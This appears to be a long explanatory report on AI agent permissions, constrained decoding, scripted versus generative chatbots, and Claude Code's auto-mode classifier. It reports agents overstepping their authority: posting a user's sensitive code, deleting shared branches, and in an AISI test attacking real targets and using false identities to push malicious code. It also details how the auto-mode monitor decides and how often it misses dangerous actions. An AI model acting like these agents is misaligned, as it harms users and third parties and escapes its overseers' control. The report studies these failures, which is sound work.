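People who don't write software seem more cautious about standing permissions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 such people as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

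Despite this caution, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the group with rules, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the system asked. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. It does show that a list made up mostly of "ask" entries leaves nearly all the decisions for later.

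### Access broader than the task

An agent's permissions often cover more than the user's current request. If a user connects an email account so that an agent can suggest messages to delete, the agent can probably delete them too. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within what the user has authorised. Its 286 tasks, based on 44 real cases, deliberately left unauthorised actions possible. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent found the fix but also posted the user's sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

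Across 6,864 runs with four recent models, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the program running it. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed the rate overall. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a defence against prompt injection would miss many of these cases.

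Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues didn't choose which agents asked, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks prompted a question. The simulated user also always refused unauthorised proposals, but the people in Yan's study often didn't.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious case in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

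In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. Bhushan (2026) explains in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents' capabilities were broader than the authority people had meant to give them. AISI had not told the agents to keep their activity within the simulated network. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

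AISI warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were acting on real targets. It now plans to justify internet access for each test, restrict network connections more finely and monitor tests as they run.

A list of download sites would have been much narrower than open internet access, but it might not have been enough, because such lists often include GitHub, where much of the unsanctioned activity took place. The GitHub entry would have permitted only what AISI intended only if it let agents download files but not create accounts, post messages or propose changes to other people's code.

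## Does limiting a model to valid answers make it less accurate?

Researchers have measured both large losses and large gains in accuracy from limiting a model to valid answers. The losses may seem surprising, since an invalid answer can't be right anyway. Much of the disagreement comes from other differences between the constrained and unconstrained tests, such as the prompt, how much room the model had to reason, or the rule for scoring its answers.

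### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on tasks such as school mathematics problems and joining the last letters of several names. The models answered in ordinary prose, in JSON requested by the prompt, or in a "JSON mode" meant to enforce valid JSON. On the reasoning tasks, scores generally fell as the restrictions became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better. For example, it significantly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score at choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

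Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply to the last-letter task, so it gave an answer before working it out. Tam and colleagues also tried a newer interface that enforces a complete schema. With it, GPT-4o mini scored lower than in prose on the mathematics problems (91.7% versus 94.6%) but higher on last letters (86.1% versus 83.1%).

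In November 2024, .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts for prose and JSON mode were different. One JSON-mode prompt told the model it "must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts.

| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
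|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small. Four points on the 150-question last-letter test is about six answers, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. But the objection about the prompts is strong and doesn't depend on the reruns.

Kurt also showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on how answers are scored. In one set of recorded prose replies, a strict search pattern found the right answer 35% of the time and a more flexible one 61%, because the strict pattern missed replies such as "AAA R" for "AAAR". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports a similar spread in mathematics, where three rules for extracting the answer from the same text gave scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. Answers are easy to extract from constrained output, so it compares better with prose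 under a strict rule than under a lenient one.

### Room to reason

Limiting a model to a fixed set of outputs can make it less accurate in some ways that a better prompt can't fix. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before writing each token. Writing out its reasoning gives it more steps, because each token can build on the ones before. If "yes" and "no" are the only permitted outputs, the model has to answer in one token, without those extra steps.

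*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model with a finite set of permitted outputs and no room to reason can solve only problems in a class called $TC^0$, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether any route leads from one town to another on a map of one-way roads is outside that class unless $TC^0$ equals a larger class, $NL$, which researchers widely believe it does not. If they are right, no fixed model that can write only "yes" or "no" can solve the route problem for maps of every size.

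This result doesn't tell us whether a particular model will fail on a map of twenty towns. It also doesn't apply if the model can reason before the constraint starts. Banerjee and colleagues' remedy is to replace a grammar $G$ for the answer with

$$G_a \to R\,G ,$$

where $R$ is reasoning and $G$ is still the original list of answers. They proved that for any computation that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, some model can carry it out under such a grammar, using one token per step. A particular trained model may still reason badly.

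The CRANE method lets the model write freely and applies the mask only between two markers. The table shows accuracy on word problems whose answers are formulas.

| | No reasoning, open | No reasoning, constrained | Reasoning, open | Reasoning, answer constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| QwQ 32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

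When the models did not reason, the constraint changed these scores by only one or two points. All three models did best when they reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the formula.

Requiring a tool call can also keep a model from writing out its reasoning. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o mini hard competition problems. It solved 60% when it could reason in prose and 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it then usually wrote only the call's arguments.

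Developers can let a model write freely before constraining its answer, in either one pass or two. In January, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a one-pass method in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, which starts the constraint. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, have the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with the draft as context. On school mathematics, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. The second pass takes extra time and tokens.

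### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Asking for JSON in a prompt can change a model's answer even if nothing enforces the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems, and compared answers in free prose with answers in four formats, first when the format was only requested and then when it was also enforced.

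Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect was already present when the model was only asked for the format. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. One likely reason is that the models wrote less, since 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the prose replies to the same questions. Answering freely first and reformatting afterwards significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two.

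Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Fan argues that such models may seem unaffected only because the tests are too easy for them. On hard mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in prose and 88.7% in JSON, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens. On still harder problems, Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven answers out of 133.

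Verma reaches the opposite conclusion about the source of the loss, in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". The source may differ between models and set-ups.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested masking with the prompt and the expected format held fixed. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve problems and one only to extract answers from another model's reasoning. They distinguished three kinds of constraint:

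- A format constraint enforces the structure of the output, such as a JSON object with an answer field that accepts any text.
- A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right. The last letters of four names must be four letters, and an answer in the AIME mathematics competition must be a whole number from 0 to 999.
- A reasoning constraint restricts how the model works towards an answer, for example by making it start with "Let's think step by step".

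The table shows accuracy on the last-letter task when the models reasoned freely before giving a constrained answer.

| | Open | Format enforced | Format and validity enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Llama gained the most from a validity constraint, at 17.4 points. On school mathematics, a last-letter task and a harder version of it with eight names, the average score with both constraints was at least as high as the open-generation score in every comparison.

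Some of the gains were real corrections. In one case, a model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the validity constraint requiring four letters, it answered "oyaa". Other gains came from formatting, such as "hene" instead of "h e n e", or 28 instead of 28.00. A lenient scorer would have accepted both versions.

Strict scoring also explains the most dramatic result. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics when the prompt asked it to reason in JSON, and 86.7% when the decoder enforced the format and validity. Only 0.2% of its open replies had passed the format check, which rejected even valid JSON inside a Markdown code block. The higher score is a real improvement for a program that can't read such replies, but it doesn't reflect better mathematical ability.

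Constraining how a model reasons had mixed results. On AIME problems, making models start with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3.5 27B's average from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that choosing a helpful constraint may require knowing in advance which reasoning works.

They also ran a small test in which four models classified film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Limiting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the researchers allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", but left the prompt asking for the original two words, accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. Allowlist entries should therefore be words the model is likely to produce in response to the prompt.

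### Why masking can't make a listed answer less likely

Nguyen and colleagues also proved that masking can't lower the probability of the right answer, provided that the list permits it and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The proof has four steps:

1. Let the right answer $Y^*$ consist of $T$ tokens, to which the open model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_T$. The model writes the whole answer with probability $P(Y^*) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$.
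2. At step $t$, let $Z_t$ be the total probability of all permitted tokens. It can't exceed 1.
3. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by $Z_t$. Every token of the right answer is permitted, so its probability becomes $p_t / Z_t$, which is at least $p_t$.
4. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability under the mask:

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*) .$$

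The mask raises the probability of a permitted answer if it removes any token that the model might have written along the way. If the model would only have written answers on the list, the probability stays the same. With randomness turned off, a model whose preferred tokens form a permitted answer will still write that answer.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier two-car example, in which masking distorts the probabilities. If "blue car" is right, masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%, but also raises the probability of the wrong answer, "red car", from 6% to 60%. Both increases come from the 58% of cases in which the open model would have written something unlisted. Masking is therefore slightly more accurate than accepting the first open answer, but much less accurate than discarding unlisted answers and trying again, which gives "blue car" 86% of the time.

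Under the theorem, an answer is also correct only if it is in the expected format. Reddy and colleagues give the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, whose solution is 14. A model that had to start with a JSON answer field wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. After a free draft, it wrote 14. If the model would have replied "The answer is 14" without the JSON requirement, that reply would be wrong under the theorem because it isn't JSON. A program that needs JSON couldn't use the reply, but a person would have preferred it to 27.

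If the constraint also covers the reasoning, the theorem no longer rules out a loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano's math accuracy fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced an XML format. The model often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not cause a similar drop, possibly because the model's training had focused on JSON.

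*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the theorem. A small model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid whether JSON was requested in the prompt or the decoder enforced the same schema, but the share of correct outputs fell from 91.5% with prompting to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

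A mask that permits every valid output should hardly affect a model whose outputs are all valid. Either something else differed between the two conditions, or the decoder was stricter than the validity check, for instance about spacing or the order of fields. Developers can test for a loss of accuracy by comparing results on the same prompt with the mask on and off. Checking only validity would have shown 100% both times. Training the model with the mask may also help. In *GrammarRL*, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

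### When the right answer isn't on the list

The theorem's main condition is that the list contains the right answer. If it doesn't, as can happen with a list of products or prewritten replies, the model can't answer correctly, however capable it is. The validity constraints in Nguyen and colleagues' tests avoided this problem because they specified the form of the answer. The last letters of four names always make a four-letter string, so requiring four letters can't exclude the right answer.

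Suppose an open model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a model with a closed list answers 88% correctly when the right answer is listed. If the list covers a share $c$ of the questions, the closed model's overall accuracy is

$$0.88 \times c + 0 \times (1 - c) = 0.88c .$$

| Questions whose right answer is listed | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0% | 80% |
| 95% | 83.6% | 80% |
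| 91% | 80.1% | 80% |
| 85% | 74.8% | 80% |

Suppose a model limited to a list answers 88% of questions correctly when the right answer is on the list, while open generation answers 80% of all questions correctly. The two are equally accurate when the list covers $0.80 / 0.88$, or about 91%, of questions. The eight-point advantage therefore disappears once about one question in eleven has no right answer on the list. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Coverage is measured by questions rather than list entries, so one missing answer to a common question can matter more than a hundred missing answers to rare ones.

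The more accurate a model is under open generation, the more complete a list has to be to avoid making it less accurate. If a list gave the same improvements as the validity constraints in the last-letter test, Llama 3 8B would break even at about 75% coverage, because its accuracy was 53.6% without the constraints and 71.0% with them. Qwen3.5 27B, which gained 1.8 points, would need 98%. The same list can therefore help a weak model and make its stronger replacement less accurate.

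Coverage can also fall over time. In the earlier example of an ageing list, 2% of the good entries went bad each month. Suppose the list starts with full coverage, questions are spread evenly across its entries, and when an entry goes bad, the list no longer contains the right answer to its question, as when a telephone number changes. Without a review, coverage falls to 92% after four months and 90% after five, so the closed model becomes less accurate than the open one during the fifth month.

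## How do assistants with prewritten replies compare with generative ones in use?

An assistant with prewritten replies usually works in two steps. A program classifies whatever the user says, for example as a refund request or a complaint about poor sleep, and then sends the reply that a person wrote for that class. Either step can fail, even if people have checked every reply. If the program picks the right class 90% of the time, and the reply suits 90% of the messages in that class, about 81% of messages get a suitable answer.

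### Google's Smart Reply

Google's Smart Reply suggested three short answers to an incoming email, all chosen from a list. Its neural network could have written answers freely, but it had learned from real emails, and common replies such as "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone" could offend. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain in *Smart Reply* that they limited the network to a list because removing rude words from its vocabulary would not have solved this problem.

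The developers built the list from a few million of the most frequent sentences in anonymised emails. They defined 100 groups by meaning, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", with three to five examples of each. Software extended these labels to sentences with similar wording and searched the rest for new groups. Human raters then checked whether the top sentences in each group matched its label.

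The network ran a beam search over a trie of these replies. When it kept 16 partial replies at each step, it found the same best reply as a search of the whole list 93% of the time. The network strongly favoured replies that agreed, so the system often had to search again among negative replies to give users a real choice. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", it offered two ways of accepting and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

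Smart Reply also used a separate model to screen out emails that the list was unlikely to suit, namely those that needed no reply, raised sensitive topics or asked open-ended questions. Only about 11% of messages got suggestions. Even so, the system helped with 10% of all replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, Google's email app at the time. It made about 12,900 different suggestions a day.

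A later version kept a fixed list but searched it faster. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, computed a vector $\mathbf{h}_y$ for every reply $y$ in advance. When an email $x$ arrived, the system computed its vector $\mathbf{h}_x$ and looked for the replies with the highest score,

$$S(x,y) = \mathbf{h}_x \cdot \mathbf{h}_y + \alpha \log P(y) .$$

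The first term measures how well the reply fits the email. The second favours replies that are common in general, with $\alpha$ setting how much this counts. Adding the second term changed the system's top suggestion for a question about printing a document from "It's printed." to "Yes, I did.", the kind of general reply that users were more likely to choose. Users clicked on the final version's suggestions slightly more often than on the original's, and the final version took 1% of the time.

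Google has since moved to generated replies, which can be tailored to each user's style in a way that a shared list can't. In September 2024, Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* announced longer suggestions from its Gemini model, because users sometimes want to say more than "Sounds good to me!" In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced Suggested Replies, describing them as drafts in the user's own tone and style, free to everyone. Gemini learns that style from the user's past emails, including their usual greetings, according to Fortune (2026).

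Gmail users can ignore a bad suggested reply or edit it before sending it. A chatbot's reply goes straight to the user, who may be unwell, so a bad reply can do harm before anyone checks it.

### Tessa

Researchers at several US universities built Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women. It led users through eight scripted conversations. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the designers spent six months checking its replies to 2,409 users, who had sent 52,129 comments.

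A sentence that is harmless on its own can be harmful in context. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back". The designers changed the reply to thank users for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer praised the plan not to eat, but it didn't address it either.

Tessa also misinterpreted users' messages. One user wrote that negative conversations about bodies were "only hurting myself". The phrase triggered a crisis script, which asked about suicide and then kept the user in a loop until they gave up. Another user asked what "no fat talk" meant, a term Tessa had just used, and Tessa had no answer.

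The designers rewrote replies, switched off irrelevant triggers and chose between replies using software that detects a comment's tone. In the last 26,305 comments they reviewed, they found only minor errors. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours, which suggests that a small team can maintain a narrow script.

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it gave her advice on losing weight, including a calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after receiving her screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023).

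By then, Tessa could write its own answers. Michiel Rauws, chief executive of Cass, the company that ran it, said a 2022 upgrade had added a generative question-and-answer feature. He said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Rauws said AI-generated answers came with disclaimers, and that the weight-loss advice had included a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. The generative feature was therefore very probably the source of that advice.

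The origin of an earlier complaint is less clear. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but a leader of the original design team denied that the team had written it. If Rauws is right, someone had added unsuitable text to the script, and restricting Tessa to prewritten replies would not have blocked it.

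*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, a commentary on the case, argues that even the original Tessa wasn't truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to detect tone. Chan and colleagues also call it a hybrid. But that algorithm only chose among prewritten replies, whereas the 2022 upgrade let Tessa write new ones. NEDA had chosen a chatbot restricted to prewritten replies, but its supplier was able to remove that restriction.

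Scripted chatbots for eating disorders are still in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with one of them over its first six months. The results come from users who answered a survey, so they may leave out people who stopped using the chatbot.

### The Woebot trial

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Woebot Health, whose chatbot, Woebot, guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 US adults to one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks. In the trial, 79 people used a rules-based version and 81 used a version with generative elements. Participants didn't know which version they had.

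Both versions asked how the user felt and why, summed up the problem, and asked whether the summary was right. They then led the user through an exercise, such as challenging a negative thought or listing things to be grateful for.

| | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems reflected accurately | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |
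| Days active | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The generative version reflected users' problems much better than the version with prewritten replies, but its users were no more satisfied. Most people in both groups thought they had the generative version. Woebot Health suggests that people may find a chatbot empathic because it checks whether it has understood them, even when it hasn't. Asking for confirmation also lets an assistant with prewritten replies catch a misclassification before acting on it.

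The 98% and 69% are the shares of summaries that users accepted, not an expert's judgement of their accuracy. In the paper's example, a user says the day was stressful and they feel depressed. The generative version replies that the day's stress seems to have left them feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much". People easily agree with a paraphrase of their own words, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and a program that must fit every problem into a set category will sometimes pick the wrong one.

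There were no serious adverse events in either group, and no adverse events caused by the app. All 2,207 generated replies passed the research team's check against four rules: no medical advice, no diagnosis, no offensive language and no answers to off-topic questions. If the replies are treated as independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.14%, or about 1,400 in a million.

These rules work as a denylist, so a reply could pass and still be unsuitable. The team noted four such replies, three of them in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth reply, to a user who had said only that they were hungover, said that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A writer preparing replies for a mental health app would probably not have approved that sentence.

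### What the trial leaves open

The generative version had several safeguards. If a classifier detected that a user might harm themselves or someone else, the app withheld the message from the language model and offered a list of helplines. Another classifier redirected off-topic messages. The prompt included instructions on what to avoid, a filter from the model's supplier screened for harmful content, and a final check looked for banned words and formatting errors. The trial therefore compared prewritten text with heavily filtered text, not open generation, inside the same structured exercises.

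It also excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. A bad reply could be most dangerous for these users, so the lack of serious events is weak evidence that either version would be safe for them.

Woebot Health ran the trial on its own product in late 2023, and its staff reviewed the replies. The models, mainly `text-davinci-003`, were already dated. Current models would probably write better replies, but the results can't show how much better they would be or how often they would break the rules.

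The trial was too small to detect modest differences between the versions. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true difference in satisfaction between about 2.5 points in favour of the rules-based version and 1.5 points in favour of the generative one. That rules out a large difference over two weeks. Woebot Health also saw no difference in symptoms, but it says the study was too small to be sure there was none. In March 2024, after the trial, the company said that people still wrote all the text in its live product.

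Larger reviews don't settle the question either. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined 17 comparisons of chatbots with control groups of young people. Retrieval-based chatbots, which look up stored replies, had the most reliable effect on depression. Rule-based ones had a smaller but statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of generative chatbots was potentially large but too uncertain to be significant.

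Most of this evidence compares each kind of chatbot with something else, and Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies have tested the two kinds against each other. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of chatbots for university students, draws no causal conclusions about design because the few comparable studies also differed in year, country, type of therapy and control group.

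### Combining the two

Many newer systems use both kinds of reply. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of chatbots with a generative component. It cites five systems that keep generation inside a rule-based therapy programme, and five that surround the model with layers such as content filters and risk classifiers. Some, including Woebot, do both. Simpler measures were more common. Twelve systems used a model trained further on selected data, and nine relied at least partly on prompt instructions. These counts come from published research, which may not reflect what commercial developers do.

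A typical hybrid uses a language model to write the conversation around exercises written by people. Clare, a chatbot tested in Germany, matches what a user says to a prewritten exercise and uses a language model to write empathetic replies. A Belgian system uses ChatGPT for ordinary supportive conversation but bypasses it when a classifier detects a high-risk topic. The user then gets a prewritten reply with crisis line details, which someone has to keep up to date.

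A fixed reply makes sense in a crisis because the right response is fairly predictable and a mistake can do serious harm. HopeBot, which relied on prompts to constrain its model, gave generic reassurance in response to simulated suicidal messages instead of directing the user to emergency care. But a prewritten crisis reply helps only if the classifier recognises the crisis, and it can also start when there is no crisis, as Tessa's did.

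The studies in the review provide little evidence of how often such failures occur. Only two of the 21 reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined the term. Olisaeloka and colleagues call for larger and longer trials that compare generative chatbots directly with rule-based ones and measure harms as well as benefits.

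## Can a person or a model judge what the list does not cover?

When an agent wants to do something that isn't on its allowlist, the system can refuse, ask a person, ask another model, or run the action in a sandbox that limits its effects. Anthropic describes one of its own incidents, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

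Refusing would protect the server, but a user who wanted those branches deleted would have to do it by hand. Asking the user would settle the matter if the user read the question. A second model could answer immediately but would have to guess what the user meant. A sandbox without network access would let the agent delete the local branches and prevent it from reaching the server.

Claude Code supports all four. When the list does not cover an action, `dontAsk` mode refuses it, Manual mode prompts the user, and auto mode has a second model review it. A sandbox can be used with any of these modes. Anthropic has changed the default from user approval to model review. Auto mode became the starting mode on individual and team plans in August 2026 and is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. In OpenAI's Codex, approval requests still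 go to the user by default, with a reviewing model as an option, according to OpenAI.

### What people approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. But people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, so the comparison doesn't show how carefully they read the prompts.

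Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

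| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than auto mode stopped alone.

The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline in attention as prompts accumulate is called approval fatigue.

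The study has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked, and an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, people protecting their own files would have to be several times more careful than these testers to match the classifier on commands this obviously bad.

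Developers also report approving coding agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't show why awareness didn't lead to closer review.

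Part of the problem is that approval prompts can show too little for users to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let every action run without a prompt, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

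*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show users only the raw command on a single line. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes an approver that also takes a command's consequences into account, in a system that can roll back any command it blocks. It compares this design with YoloFS, which summarises the changes after every command and lets the agent inspect and undo them.

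Asking for approval less often could also help. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered, and the best policy depended on how quickly attention was assumed to fade.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode has its own allowlist, and a model judges most of what falls outside it. The documentation from Anthropic describes the order of the checks, leaving aside some exceptions:

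1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, apart from the broad ones that auto mode suspends.
2. It approves actions that only read, such as opening or searching files.
3. It approves edits to files inside the project folder, apart from certain protected files.
4. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

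Edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control, which records changes to files. Anthropic says skipping the check also avoids slowing down routine coding.

The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes goes ahead. If the action is flagged, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. This saves computation because most actions never need the longer check.

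The classifier's instructions work more like a denylist. In March they contained more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling security logs and sending internal data outside the company, along with some exceptions. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which a written list can't settle in advance.

In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something harmful, or tool results, because they can contain instructions from an attacker. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The current version also gives the classifier the project's standing instructions and, before commands that could discard work, a report on unsaved changes.

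In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent goes too far while trying to help. A classifier given only the tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

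### Anthropic's error rates

In March, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked real actions by its employees' agents, and how often it missed dangerous ones.

| | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false denials from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but let through more of the dangerous actions. The sample had only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

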